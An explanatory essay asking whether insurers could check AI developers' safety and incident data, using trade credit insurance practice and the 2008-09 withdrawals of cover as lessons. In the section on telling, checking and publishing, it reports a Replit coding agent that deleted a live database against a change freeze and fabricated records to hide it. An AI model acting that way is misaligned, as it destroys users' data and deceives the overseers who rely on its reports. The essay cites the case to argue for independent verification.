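# Could insurers verify AI developers' safety and incident data? Lessons from trade credit insurance

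## Why insurers need information about the risks they cover

Trade credit insurance pays a seller when a business customer fails to pay its invoices. Companies often deliver goods or services weeks or months before they are paid, so the seller is in effect lending to its customer, usually without seeing the customer's books. The insurer takes on most of that risk for a fee. To avoid paying out more than it takes in, it gathers financial information about the customers and decides how much cover to offer on each one. The European Systemic Risk Board's *Issues note on macroprudential aspects of trade credit insurance* (2022) puts the trade credit risk that insurers covered worldwide in 2020 at around €2.4 trillion.

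AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic also hold information that matters to outsiders, about how their systems behave in safety tests and what has gone wrong in use. One proposal is to let insurers examine this information. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that firms which assess AI systems for a fee have little money at stake in the risks they assess, whereas an insurer pays for the failures it missed. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and several co-authors work for insurers, so the argument comes partly from people who would sell the insurance.

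Trade credit insurers already look into other companies' private affairs, which raises two questions about AI. Could insurers obtain, check and pass on similar evidence about AI developers' safety and incidents? And does an insurer's interest in avoiding losses lead it to produce safety information that others can rely on?

### Premiums, limits and capital

An insurer takes on losses that its customer could not afford in return for a payment that the customer can afford, which is roughly how the Bank of England's *What does insurance cover?* describes the business. The customer is called the policyholder, and the payment is called the premium. The deductible is the part of a loss that the policyholder bears before the insurer pays anything, and the policy limit is the most that the insurer will pay, usually over a year. If a company with a deductible of $100,000 and a limit of $10 million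 loses $3 million, it receives $2.9 million. If it loses $15 million, it receives $10 million and bears the other $5 million itself.

Underwriting is deciding whether to insure a risk, at what price and on what conditions. For example, a fire insurer might ask whether a warehouse has sprinklers and charge less if it does.

Once an insurer has sold policies, it has to be able to pay the claims. *The prudential regulation of insurers under Solvency II* (Swain and Swallow, Bank of England, 2015) sets out a typical insurer's accounts. The insurer estimates how many claims will come and how large they will be, and sets aside that amount. Its capital, roughly what it owns minus what it owes, absorbs losses larger than the estimate. *Solvency UK*, from the Association of British Insurers, explains the current British standard, which requires enough capital to absorb the losses from a stress so severe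 that it is expected only once in 200 years. An insurer can also buy its own insurance, called reinsurance. If it has written a $50 million policy and wants to keep only $10 million of the risk, it can pay a reinsurer to take the other $40 million.

Insurers have to estimate the risks they cover, and some risks are much easier to estimate than others. Swain and Swallow contrast motor insurance, where insurers can forecast losses fairly reliably, with employers' liability insurance, where claims from asbestos disease far exceeded what insurers had expected. AI seems closer to the asbestos case because it is changing so quickly. AI agents are systems that plan and take actions, such as moving funds or changing software, with little or no supervision. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an agent can complete without human help is doubling roughly every four months. Last year's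 claims therefore come from systems quite unlike the ones an insurer is covering now. An insurer that cannot rely on past claims needs to know more about the system it is covering.

### Adverse selection and moral hazard

People seeking insurance usually know more about their own risk than the insurer does. *Markets with asymmetric information* (2001), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' announcement of that year's economics prize, lists this among its standard examples of asymmetric information. This gap creates two problems.

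Adverse selection is the tendency of riskier parties to seek more insurance when the insurer cannot tell them apart from safer ones. A family on a flood plain wants flood cover more than a family on a hill, and a single price for both will look cheap to one and dear to the other. The economists Liran Einav and Amy Finkelstein give figures that make the mechanism easy to follow (Einav and Finkelstein (2011), in *Selection in Insurance Markets*). Suppose that a quarter of an insurer's potential customers will cost it 20 each on average, and three quarters will cost it 4. If the insurer cannot distinguish them, it has to charge the average:

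0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 4 = 8

The safer customers would pay up to 7.5, well above the 4 they would cost the insurer, but they will not pay 8, so they leave. Only the riskier customers remain, and the insurer now has to charge 20 to break even. With better information, the insurer could have offered the safer customers their own price and kept everyone in the market.

In an example from Trout and colleagues, two AI voice agents that give customers financial advice may look alike from outside, even though one has output filters and human oversight and the other has neither. Survey results suggest that insurers do not see such differences well. Trout and colleagues cite one survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, and another in which only one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous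 agents. "Adequate" and "mature" are different standards. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that the underwriters may have picked better-run customers, but doubt that this explains the whole gap.

Adverse selection does not always occur, though. In the American market for long-term care insurance, people who expected to need care bought more cover, but so did cautious people, such as those who wore seat belts and got flu shots, and this second group needed less care. Finkelstein and a co-author found that the two effects cancelled out, a result recounted in *Selection and Asymmetric Information in Insurance Markets* (Einav and Finkelstein, 2011). Something similar could happen with AI if the developers keenest on insurance are the careful ones, but Trout and colleagues expect adverse selection by default.

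Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. A cyclist with theft insurance might stop using a second lock, and an AI company with liability cover might skip a round of testing. Deductibles help because they leave the policyholder with part of the loss. An insurer often cannot distinguish moral hazard from adverse selection using claims figures alone. If customers with more cover make more claims, they may have been riskier from the start or they may have become careless after buying it. The insurer needs information before it sells the policy to guard against adverse selection, and while the policy runs to guard against moral hazard.

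Insurers can also protect themselves without asking many questions. They can offer a much lower premium to anyone who accepts a higher deductible, a method the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits the economist Joseph Stiglitz with explaining. Customers who expect few losses identify themselves by taking the offer. This works for the insurer but produces no test result or inspection report that anyone else could use.

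### The company assessed is not the company insured

In most insurance, the insurer assesses its own customer or that customer's property. Trade credit insurance instead involves three parties: a seller, a buyer and an insurer. The seller is the policyholder, who buys the policy, pays the premium and owes duties under the contract. The buyer is the seller's customer, whose ability to pay is what the policy insures. The insurer has a contract with the seller but none with the buyer. Trade Treasury Payments' *What is trade credit insurance* contrasts this with property insurance, where the policyholder is itself the risk. The *Glossary of TCI Terms* from the International Credit Insurance & Surety Association (ICISA) defines credit underwriting as an assessment of the financial condition of buyers.

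Suppose a steel company sells €500,000 of steel to a machine builder on 60 days' credit and insures the debt. The insurer checks the machine builder's finances and sets a credit limit, the most it will cover for that buyer. It can usually lower this limit for future deliveries. If the machine builder becomes insolvent before it pays, a typical European policy covers 80 to 90 percent of the loss, or €400,000 to €450,000. The steel company bears the rest, which gives it a reason to choose its customers carefully.

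The machine builder may never learn that the policy exists, as the ESRB notes when comparing trade credit insurance with bank guarantees, which the buyer normally arranges. A company in this position has made the insurer no promises, so its reason to cooperate is commercial. If the insurer sets a low limit, the steel company may demand payment in advance.

The usual contract also addresses both problems described above. Most policies cover all of a seller's sales to other companies, so the seller cannot insure only its riskiest buyers. The insurer can withdraw cover on a buyer at short notice, so the seller has to keep monitoring that buyer after the policy starts. According to the ABI, the insurer also monitors the buyers and tells the seller about changes that might affect their ability to pay.

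### Two kinds of concern about solvency

A company is solvent when it can pay what it owes. A trade credit insurer wants to know whether the buyer is solvent, because an unpaid invoice becomes a claim. It also wants to stay solvent itself, which depends on its total exposure, capital and reinsurance as well as on any single buyer.

These concerns often lead to the same decision. If a buyer's accounts deteriorate, the insurer cuts that buyer's limit, which protects the insurer's own capital. In a crisis, they can lead to different decisions. Insurers covered about €40 billion of trade credit in Belgium at the end of 2019, but €31 billion in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The government introduced a support scheme in April, and cover soon returned to about its earlier level. The ESRB attributes these swings to insurers' economic choices rather than to changes in trade. Belgian companies'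 finances are unlikely to have recovered within weeks, but the scheme had changed who would bear the losses.

Capital rules can strengthen the incentive to cut cover. Regulators base the capital requirement on past losses, which are lower because trade credit insurers reduced their cover in earlier crises. An insurer that kept its cover through the next crisis might therefore face losses it could not easily absorb. So when an insurer lowers its limit on a buyer, outsiders can't easily tell whether the buyer is in trouble or the insurer is worried about its own finances.

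The same ambiguity would arise with AI. An insurer could refuse to cover a developer because the developer's systems had failed a test, or because one bad event could exhaust the insurer's capital, however well the systems had done. It could also set a very low policy limit or write an exclusion, which removes a kind of loss from cover. Neither step requires the insurer to learn much about the system.

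### Where an AI developer could stand

An AI developer could have either of two roles in an insurance arrangement. One is policyholder, where the developer buys the cover and answers the insurer's questions. For instance, OpenAI might insure itself against lawsuits from people who say its chatbot harmed them. The insurer would then be assessing its own customer, as a fire insurer does, and could make answering its questions a condition of the policy.

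The developer is the supplier being assessed, as the machine builder was. A business that uses AI buys the cover, and the insurer assesses the developer. For example, a hospital group might run its appointments through an agent built on Anthropic's model and insure itself against the cost of a breakdown in that model. The hospital group would pay the premium, but much of the risk would depend on Anthropic's work. Trout and colleagues mention this sort of cover, for losses when a supplier's AI system fails and disrupts the policyholder's business.

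Businesses that use AI have losses of their own to insure. When a chatbot on Air Canada's website invented a refund policy, the airline had to honour it. An insurer covering such mistakes has reason to ask about the model as well as the airline. The developer might not answer, though, because, like the buyer in trade credit, it would have no contract with the insurer. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, so a defect in one model could also produce claims from thousands of policyholders at once. Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses that come from failures of the underlying model's provider. An insurer that followed this advice would have much less reason to examine the developer.

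### Telling, checking and publishing

The relevant information consists of safety evidence and incident data. Safety evidence, such as test results, audits and risk reports, shows how dangerous an AI system is and how well it is safeguarded. Incident data are records of harm, near misses and unintended actions involving an AI system. In one incident that Trout and colleagues list, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions to freeze all changes, and fabricated about 4,000 records that covered up the deletion.

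A developer discloses such material by giving it to an insurer, but the insurer verifies it only by checking it against evidence that the developer does not control. For example, the insurer could run a test again or pay an independent laboratory to run it, whereas reading the developer's own test report would not be enough. The Replit case shows why the source of the evidence matters, since an investigator who trusted the fabricated records would have missed the incident. Tests can also detect differences that a questionnaire would miss. When researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from several companies' models, the results varied enormously among models of similar ability, apparently because the safeguards differed. If a questionnaire had asked these companies whether they had safeguards, all of them would probably have answered "yes".

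Publication is a separate step from disclosure and verification, and neither guarantees it. British insurers send detailed figures to their regulator in private every quarter and publish a report on their financial condition once a year. In trade credit insurance, a buyer may show its accounts to the insurer in confidence. The seller then learns that the credit limit has changed, but nothing in the arrangement makes this public. Similarly, an insurer might test an AI system thoroughly and keep the results in its files. A developer might also publish a long risk report that nobody outside the company has checked.

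## How trade credit insurers collect and check financial information

Suppose a British paint manufacturer wants to supply a chain of hardware shops. It expects to deliver £200,000 of paint a month and to give the chain 60 days to pay. The manufacturer has a trade credit insurance policy, but its insurer has never covered sales to the chain and has not yet set a credit limit for it.

### From the request to the limit

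The manufacturer first works out how much the chain could owe it at any one time. Allianz Trade's *What are our responsibilities?*, a guide for policyholders, suggests dividing monthly sales by 30 and multiplying by the payment terms in days:

£200,000 ÷ 30 × 60 = £400,000

The manufacturer asks the insurer for a limit of £400,000, usually through an online portal. The insurer can approve all or part of it, or refuse.

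Insurers often answer a seller's request about a buyer instantly. Atradius, one of the three largest trade credit insurers, answers more than 80 percent of British applications instantly and aims to answer the rest within 48 hours. Coface, another of the three, reports in its *Universal Registration Document 2024* that it makes about 12,000 decisions a day and that software gives an instant answer in around 65 percent of cases. Instant answers have to rest on information the insurer already holds, so much of the checking happens before the request arrives. The insurer can then use the results for every seller that asks about the same buyer.

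Coface runs 55 centres that collect and analyse information about buyers, and it also uses about 100 outside providers. Its credit analysts grade each buyer on a common scale, and an underwriter uses the grade to decide how much to cover. The underwriter normally works in the buyer's country, and a colleague who knows the seller's business can adjust the decision. Decisions above €15 million need two signatures, and those above €40 million go to head office. Coface's risk underwriters have no sales targets, and their pay does not depend on sales. Otherwise they might be tempted to approve weak buyers to please the sellers who pay the premiums.

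Insurers do not examine every buyer, though. Many policies let the seller approve small buyers itself, up to a "discretionary limit". Under Allianz Trade's *Understanding discretionary limits*, the seller can justify an approval with a credit opinion bought from the insurer, a report from a credit agency, or the buyer's record of paying that seller. Jones (2010) writes in the World Bank primer *Trade Credit Insurance* that insurers do not always know who all the insured buyers are.

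Suppose the insurer approves a credit limit of £300,000 for the hardware chain. The manufacturer can still let the chain owe it £400,000, but anything above the limit is uninsured, as Trade Treasury Payments' *Nature and role of the credit limit* explains.

### What each source can reveal

Published accounts give the fullest picture of what a company owns, owes and earns. They follow a standard form, so the insurer can compare the hardware chain with other retailers and with its own results from earlier years. If the company is large enough to need an audit, an outside accountant has also examined the figures. But published accounts are often old. In 2020 the British government gave companies three extra months to file. Marsh's *Trade Credit Insurance*, a broker's guide for sellers, warned that the public figures for many companies were by then almost two years old, and that insurers would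 typically consider figures of that age too old to use.

Management accounts are figures a company prepares for its own managers, often monthly. They can show falling sales or dwindling cash well before published accounts do. But they come from the buyer, and usually no auditor has checked them, so a finance director could hide a problem by leaving it out. The audited accounts for the same period would probably expose a large omission, but perhaps only after the buyer had failed.

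Public records such as court judgments show that someone had to sue the buyer to get paid. That person might be a landlord or a small contractor with no connection to the insurer, so the insurer would not otherwise hear about the complaint. The court is also independent of both parties, but the debt may be many months old by the time it rules.

Visits let the insurer question managers and see the business itself. A visitor to the hardware chain might notice half-empty shelves, or find that nobody can explain why profits have fallen, neither of which the accounts would show directly. But the company can prepare for a visit, and visits cost too much to make for every small buyer.

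The insurer may cover several other companies that sell to the hardware chain, and it can ask them whether the chain is paying on time. Atradius requests this information, which it calls "trading experience", when it receives negative information about a buyer or when a seller wants a particularly high limit. The answers can show whether the buyer is paying faster or slower than before. A company may be able to make its accounts look better than they should, but it can't easily hide late payments from its suppliers.

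Payment reports are therefore the closest this system comes to routine verification, since they come from people the buyer does not control. But suppliers have some reason not to report late payment, because they may lose their own cover on the buyer if they do. Payment reports can also miss a struggling buyer that keeps paying on time with borrowed money until its bank stops lending.

The insurer can compare these sources to find contradictions that neither would reveal alone. For example, the chain's management accounts might show plenty of cash while five suppliers are waiting for overdue payments.

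### Why insurers wanted management accounts in 2008 and 2009

During the financial crisis, trade credit insurers' claims rose from 45 percent of premiums in 2007 to 85 percent in 2008, according to Jones. Published accounts did little to help insurers predict which companies would fail next, because many described business before the crisis. Fabrice Desnos ran the British arm of Euler Hermes (now Allianz Trade), which was then the country's largest trade credit insurer. In Accountancy Age's *‘Insolvencies are not our fault,’ says Euler chief* (2009), he argued that in a crisis nobody could rely on performance figures from two years earlier. Euler Hermes began asking buyers for management accounts, and asking more often.

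The frozen food company McCain reportedly refused to provide the financial information its suppliers' insurer wanted. In April 2009 Just Food reported that Euler Hermes had withdrawn cover from suppliers to McCain's British business, although the insurer would not confirm it. In a letter, the insurer called McCain's latest accounts, which ran to June 2007, "too old for underwriting purposes". It would reconsider only if it saw audited accounts to June 2008 and management accounts to December. McCain replied that it had an exemplary record of paying its bills and always filed its accounts on time, at the end of April.

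McCain could have been paying everyone promptly and meeting its legal deadline even though the insurer's latest accounts for it were at least 21 months old. The insurer cut its cover because it could not see McCain's current position. A supplier told only that its limit had gone would not have known whether the insurer lacked recent information or had found that McCain's position was bad.

In another case, Euler Hermes withdrew cover on the clothing retailer Bay Trading when the retailer's auditors were about to issue a warning about its accounts. Bay Trading collapsed soon afterwards. Companies accused insurers of making businesses fail by withdrawing cover, and Desnos replied that insurers had become scapegoats. It is hard to tell whether losing cover causes such failures, because a company whose auditors are worried might fail anyway, but would also find it harder to survive if its suppliers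 suddenly wanted cash.

In Accountancy Age's *Phobia over secret accounts threatens recovery, says Desnos* (2009), Desnos acknowledged that 15 to 20 percent of Euler Hermes's customers had seen their cover fall or disappear. A regional director at Atradius told CFO that the company had cut less than 5 percent of its portfolio. These percentages measure different things, so they do not show that Euler Hermes was harsher. Both insurers advised buyers to hand over recent figures.

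The British government introduced a £5 billion scheme that let companies top up cover reduced by the three largest insurers. Accountancy Age reported that the government planned to rely on the same documents as the private insurers. A company that refused to share its management accounts could therefore not expect more generous treatment from the government.

### Why buyers cooperate

The hardware chain has no contract with the insurer, but ignoring its questions could be expensive. If the insurer sets a low limit and the paint manufacturer responds by demanding payment in advance, the chain loses up to £400,000 of credit from this supplier alone. It then has to find that money elsewhere, and other suppliers with the same insurer may make the same demand.

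Recent figures can also help a buyer. Desnos pointed out that when the economy recovered, companies would be publishing accounts for 2008 and 2009 that looked terrible. A recovering company could show an insurer its current figures to avoid being judged on its worst year. Marsh similarly advises sellers who want to appeal against a limit to ask the buyer for newer or more detailed accounts and send them to the insurer.

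Insurers try to reassure buyers that it is safe to disclose their finances. Allianz Trade's *Buyer resources* asks for the latest annual and interim statements, preferably audited, but the insurer will also consider a few key figures or rough ranges. Allianz Trade promises not to share the data with anyone outside the company, including the buyer's suppliers, and offers an enforceable non-disclosure agreement.

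Buyers often don't know the insurer contacting them, which makes them wary. Allianz Trade's *Client Name Disclosure* tells sellers that letting the insurer mention their name raises the insurer's success rate in getting information by up to 90 percent. The figure comes from marketing material, but the effect is plausible, since the request then concerns a supplier whose goods the buyer wants. In Allianz Trade's *Why sharing financial data is key to building your business*, a credit analyst who makes these requests writes that companies refuse more often because they distrust a third party than because they have something to hide. The insurer can't easily tell which reason applies, so a sound but secretive company may get the same low limit as one in trouble.

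The pressure on buyers to share financial information also depends on how many of their suppliers buy insurance. Coface cites an industry estimate that credit insurance covers only about 13 percent of the world's trade receivables, or unpaid customer invoices. A buyer can refuse with little consequence if most of its suppliers are uninsured, or if it is so important to its suppliers that they will keep giving it credit whatever the insurer thinks.

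### Monitoring, late payment and claims

An insurer keeps collecting information after it has set a limit. AU Group's *Credit Insurance Market 2026* (2026), a broker's survey, reports that insurers monitor buyers almost continuously and cut limits more often than in the past. It attributes low claims to this monitoring, at a time when business insolvencies were at a ten-year high. In 2025 claims were 54.7 percent of premiums at Allianz Trade and 38.9 percent at Atradius, and insurers generally break even at about 70 percent. Low claims show that the insurers avoided losses, but not that they judged buyers accurately, because an insurer that cut its limits on many sound companies would also have few claims.

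The seller must help monitor its buyers. An Atradius policy states how much extra time the seller may give a late-paying buyer. Once that time runs out, the seller must stop supplying the buyer and has up to 30 days to report the debt. It must also report warning signs such as a bounced cheque. According to Trade Treasury Payments' *Credit management in credit insurance*, a seller that misses the reporting deadline may lose cover for the unpaid invoice, and often for later deliveries too. This makes it risky for a seller to hide a late payment to keep its limit.

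One seller's report can then protect others. Jones explains that when an insurer learns a buyer is in difficulty, it notifies all the suppliers it covers that sell to that buyer. A supplier that the hardware chain has always paid on time may learn of the trouble this way.

Suppose the chain becomes insolvent while it owes the paint manufacturer £400,000. The limit is £300,000 and the policy pays 90 percent of insured losses:

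Insurer pays: £300,000 × 0.9 = £270,000

Manufacturer bears: £400,000 − £270,000 = £130,000

The manufacturer's £130,000 is the £100,000 above the limit plus its 10 percent share of the insured £300,000. Before paying, the insurer normally requires the liquidator, who winds up the failed company, to acknowledge the debt. If the chain had complained that the paint was faulty, the insurer would not have paid until the dispute ended in the manufacturer's favour. If the chain had stopped paying without becoming insolvent, the manufacturer would have had to try to collect the money during a waiting period, usually 60 to 180 days. The insurer therefore pays only on well-established debts, and it learns which of its limits were mistakes.

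The insurer might also notice signs of trouble and withdraw the limit before the chain fails. A withdrawal affects only future deliveries, so paint that the manufacturer has already delivered stays insured. Some policies end cover for new deliveries at once, but Allianz Trade explains that others continue it for a further period, usually 30 days.

Suppose that on 1 June the chain owes £200,000 for paint delivered in late May, which is within the £300,000 limit. The insurer withdraws the limit that day. The manufacturer delivers £50,000 of paint on 10 June and another £50,000 on 10 July, and the chain collapses on 15 July without having paid for any of the paint. The last row of the table shows what would have happened if the manufacturer had demanded payment in advance from 1 June.

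| What happens after 1 June | Insurer pays | Manufacturer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Cover stops at once, and the manufacturer keeps selling on credit | £180,000 | £120,000 |
| Cover continues for 30 days, and the manufacturer keeps selling on credit | £225,000 | £75,000 |
| Cover stops at once, and the manufacturer demands payment in advance | £180,000 | £20,000 |

The withdrawal does not reduce what the insurer owes on the May deliveries, but it gives the manufacturer a strong reason to stop lending to the chain. This helps the manufacturer if the insurer is right. If the insurer is wrong, the manufacturer may lose a good customer and the chain may lose a supplier.

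### How the policy limits adverse selection and moral hazard

The usual policy is a whole-turnover policy, which covers all of a seller's trade customers, or all those in a particular country, at a single rate. This stops the seller from insuring only its riskiest buyers. In an example from Allianz Trade, a seller that expects €20 million of insurable sales pays €40,000 at a rate of 0.2 percent, adjusted at the end of the year if sales were higher or lower than expected.

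The arrangement favours the insurer, which can refuse individual buyers, while the seller has to submit all of its buyers for cover. Sellers can insure just one buyer or a few named buyers, but Jones notes that this may be more expensive. The insurer has to assume that the seller chose those buyers because it is worried about them.

Partial indemnity works against moral hazard because the seller's share of a loss can be large compared with its profit. With 90 percent cover, the manufacturer loses £10,000 when a buyer fails to pay an insured £100,000. If it earns £5,000 profit on each £100,000 sale, one unpaid sale cancels the profit from two others, even if the insurer had approved the buyer.

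Cancellable limits keep the seller alert during the year, but some insurers also sell non-cancellable policies, which guarantee cover for a fixed period. The ESRB considers that these increase moral hazard, because sellers may keep shipping to a failing buyer while the insurer cannot withdraw cover. They also cost more, because the insurer has to charge for the risk of being unable to reduce cover in a recession.

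However, the ability to cancel also gives insurers less reason to investigate. An insurer that can cancel within 30 days needs to know whether the hardware chain will survive the next few months, but has much less need to know whether its business is sound in the long run. It can also respond to uncertainty by cutting the limit instead of investigating further, as Euler Hermes seems to have done with McCain.

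### The size of the market and the value of private data

Trade credit insurance is a large business with few large firms. According to ICISA (2026), members of its trade association covered €3.6 trillion of exposure in 2025, collected €9 billion in premiums and paid €3.2 billion in claims. *Trade credit insurance topped 16 billion euros premium in 2024* (Nandan, 2025) reports a wider estimate from the same association, that the insurance supported about €9.25 trillion of transactions in 2024. The two figures differ partly because exposure is the amount covered at one time, whereas transactions add up over a year. With 60-day payment terms, a £300,000 limit can support £1.8 million of sales a year, because each payment makes room for another delivery.

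AU Group estimates that, excluding China's state-owned export insurer Sinosure, Allianz Trade had 30 percent of the market at the end of 2025, Atradius 22 percent and Coface 14 percent. The ESRB put the three companies' shares at 27, 19 and 15 percent in 2020, and Jones put their combined share at over 85 percent in 2010. Smaller rivals may have gained market share since 2010, but the estimates probably define the market differently.

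A new insurer would struggle to match what these companies know. Allianz Trade analyses data on 83 million businesses. A rival could buy published accounts and agency reports, but not the management accounts that buyers supplied in confidence or the payment reports that sellers sent in over many years. An insurer with more policyholders also hears about each buyer from more suppliers, so it can set better credit limits and attract more policyholders. The ESRB sees the cost of acquiring and managing such data as a barrier to entry and a possible reason for the market's concentration.

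Some smaller insurers avoid the barrier by checking less. According to Coface, they let sellers with good credit controls choose more of their own buyers, and they cover only losses above a large deductible. These insurers mainly provide money to absorb large losses and have less need to learn about individual buyers, so the sale of insurance does not guarantee that the insurer has looked closely at the risk.

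The large insurers have promised buyers that they will keep their data private, and they also have a commercial reason to do so, since the data is valuable partly because rivals do not have it. The industry also does not want to publish its judgements as ratings. ICISA's *Recommended conditions for trade credit-insurance to best support the economy* asks governments to let insurers process financial information freely, on the sole condition that the result is not a public rating.

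### What makes financial checking possible

Others created most of the conditions that trade credit insurers depend on. Accounting standards, for example, give words such as "profit" and "debt" similar meanings across companies, which lets an insurer grade millions of buyers on one scale and leave many decisions to software. If every company defined its debts its own way, the insurer would have to investigate each set of accounts separately.

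External auditors have already examined many of the accounts that insurers receive. The insurer does not pay for this work and could not afford to repeat it for every buyer. Auditors make mistakes, and the companies they audit pay their fees, but a company that wants to deceive an insurer with audited accounts has to get them past its auditor first.

Companies also fail often enough for insurers to learn from their own grading mistakes. Allianz Trade (2025) forecast 25,900 insolvencies in the UK for 2026. An insurer can check its past grades against which companies later failed, and adjust its methods if too many highly graded companies did. It could not do this if there were only one large failure every ten years. An insurer worried about a catastrophic AI accident would have this problem, though an insurer covering everyday chatbot errors might not.

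Exposures are also short. Buyers typically have 30 to 90 days to pay, so the insurer has to predict only a few months ahead. If it withdraws a buyer's limit in June on sales with 60-day terms, the last covered invoices fall due in August and its remaining risk ends soon after. Harm from an AI system could take much longer to appear, and an insurer that withdrew cover might still face claims over what the system had already done.

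Finally, a buyer usually has many suppliers, and each can see whether the buyer pays on time without special access or expertise. An insurer that covered many businesses using the same AI model could collect their reports in a similar way. But a business may not notice that a model has given bad advice or changed a record it should have left alone, because there is no missed due date to reveal the mistake.

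## What trade credit insurers have promised about transparency

On 21 April 2009 the Association of British Insurers (ABI), the industry's trade body, published a Statement of Principles on Trade Credit Insurance. According to the law blog InsureReinsure, it was the ABI's first guidance on this kind of insurance. The Statement explained how insurers decide what to cover and set out what policyholders could expect from them. Insurers had by then been withdrawing cover from suppliers to weak companies for several months, and many businesses had accused them of making the recession worse.

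### The withdrawal of cover in 2008 and 2009

Claims rose quickly as the recession began. British insurers received 8,366 trade credit claims in the last three months of 2008, 51 percent more than a year earlier, according to ABI figures in Insurance Age's *2008 sees 51% increase in trade credit claims*. The value of claims for the whole year rose from £257 million to £360 million.

Insurers had not charged enough for this. Stuart Lawson, who ran trade credit at the insurance broker Aon, told the Association of Corporate Treasurers (ACT, 2009) that over five years of the boom, premium rates had typically fallen by 35 to 40 percent while the amount insured had grown by about 45 percent. These figures imply that insurers were collecting somewhat less in total premiums for covering much more. Many had also assumed that a buyer was sound if they had heard nothing bad about it. Lawson thought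 the leading insurers had been chasing revenue instead of assessing the risks.

When claims rose, insurers cut their cover sharply. In the autumn of 2008 Atradius and Euler Hermes stopped covering suppliers to the retail chain Woolworths, and Coface did the same in October. Suppliers then pressed Woolworths for earlier payment, which drained its cash, and it collapsed at the end of the year. In February 2009 Euler Hermes reduced its cover for suppliers to the steelmaker Corus because world demand for steel had dropped. In a survey of manufacturers by the CBI, an employers' group, 72 percent said cover had become harder to get.

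Critics argued that an insurer could bring about the failure it feared. A buyer that loses its suppliers' credit has to find cash just when banks are least willing to lend, and if it fails, other companies may fail too. The collapse of Woolworths helped to bring down Zavvi, a music retailer that had looked much healthier. The government had a similar worry about banks, according to *Support to business during a recession* (2010), by Britain's National Audit Office. One bank may act sensibly when it cuts a company's credit, but if every bank does so, companies can't pay each other. Bill Grimsey, the head of the DIY chain Focus, called the insurers "fair-weather friends" and wanted the government eventually to take over the market and appoint a regulated credit assessor.

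In *Trade credit insurers*, Nick Starling, the Association of British Insurers' director of general insurance, said that withdrawal of cover was "a symptom, not a cause, of a business with problems". On this view, an insurer that cuts cover on a buyer is advising its policyholder about whom to trade with. Starling also said that insurers covered £302.5 billion of turnover in 2008, up from £282 billion in 2007.

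The turnover figures are weak evidence, because they cover the whole of 2008 and the best-known withdrawals came late that year or early in the next. Many cuts were also a poor guide to any particular buyer. Susan Ross, another broker at Aon, told ACT that the large insurers couldn't review every company when they worried about a whole industry or country, so there were "a lot of machine-driven decisions". A supplier to Corus might have learned that its insurer was pessimistic about steel, but little about Corus itself. Like Bay Trading, Woolworths doesn't settle whether the loss of cover caused the collapse, because it had already had poor earnings for a long time when its suppliers lost their cover.

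### What the Statement promised, and to whom

The ABI published a companion document, *Advice to Businesses Regarding Information Requests from Trade Credit Insurers*. According to Insurance Age's *Statement of Principles published*, it explained what information insurers could expect from policyholders and from the companies they trade with. The account below is based only on summaries of the two documents.

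| Subject | Who provides information or help | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| How insurers assess risk | Insurer | Policyholders, in general terms |
| What an assessment requires | Policyholder and buyer | Insurer |
| Openness about a buyer's finances | Buyer, directly or through the policyholder | Insurer |
| Notice before stopping or sharply cutting cover | Insurer | Policyholder |
| Reasons for stopping or sharply cutting cover | Insurer | Policyholder, on request |
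| Quick decisions on appeals | Insurer | Policyholder |
| Cooperation to keep trade going | Insurer | Banks and other lenders |

None of these commitments requires an insurer to publish what it learns about a buyer. Anyone could read the general description of how insurers assess risk, but they would not have learned from it what Euler Hermes thought of Woolworths.

Buyers received the least information under this arrangement, even though they gave the most. They could learn from the companion advice what insurers would ask for, so a finance director who had never heard of Atradius could check that a request for recent accounts was normal. But buyers were not the insurers' customers, and the summaries include no promise that insurers would tell buyers how they had been graded.

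The promise of notice was vague. *Trade Credit Insurance Claims Soar* (2009), a blog post from the same week, says insurers should "give as much notice as is reasonably possible", which sets no number of days. Notice can be expensive for an insurer. In the earlier example of the paint manufacturer, continuing cover for 30 days after the insurer lost confidence in the hardware chain raised the claim from £180,000 to £225,000. An insurer that expects a buyer to fail within weeks will probably think very little notice is reasonable.

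The promise to give reasons matters most for transparency, but it conflicts with insurers' promise to keep buyers' information confidential. Suppose the hardware chain gives the insurer confidential management accounts showing that it is running out of cash. The insurer cuts the limit, and the paint manufacturer asks why. The insurer can't describe the accounts without breaking its promise to the chain, so it might say only that the chain's finances have worsened. The manufacturer is therefore likely to get the vaguest explanation when the insurer has the best evidence. An insurer can be more specific when its reason reveals nothing private, as when Euler Hermes complained that McCain's latest accounts were too old.

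Suppliers seem to have wanted more information than they were getting. Aon told ACT that it was working to ensure that insurers could justify their credit limits and gave suppliers enough information to decide how to trade with their customers. Unlike a small supplier, a broker can press for this on behalf of many policyholders at once.

Quick appeals help a supplier that has goods ready to ship and must decide whether to demand payment first. But the supplier making the appeal usually depends on the buyer for the evidence that could change the insurer's decision. If the buyer refuses to provide newer accounts, even a fast appeal will probably leave the original decision in place.

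The commitment to work with banks reflects the insurance's role in lending. Banks often lend to suppliers against their unpaid invoices, and do so more willingly if an insurer will pay when the customer doesn't. A supplier that loses its cover may therefore also lose its loan. Cooperation between insurer and bank could prevent that, but the insurer would only be sharing its views privately with one more party.

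If AI insurers made similar promises, a hospital group that lost its cover could ask why, but other hospitals using the same model could not.

### How the government encouraged insurers to sign

InsureReinsure reported that eight major credit insurers had agreed to follow the Statement. It was not legally binding, so a policyholder that received no reasons could not have sued an insurer just for ignoring it.

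The government gave insurers one practical reason to sign. The day after the ABI published the Statement, the government announced in the Budget a scheme that let suppliers buy extra state-backed cover. Only insurers that had signed the Statement could offer the scheme, according to the Department for Business, Enterprise and Regulatory Reform's *Government's trade credit insurance top up scheme goes live* (2009). Euler Hermes, Atradius and Coface agreed to offer it from the start, and HCC joined later.

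The government put mild pressure on insurers to sign the Statement. An insurer that refused could not sell the government's extra cover, but it could continue its ordinary business. The government's announcements mention no check on whether insurers kept their promises, and no penalty for breaking them. Lord Mandelson, the Business Secretary, wrote in the trade magazine Insurance Times that he would "strongly advise" all insurers to follow the Statement's rules.

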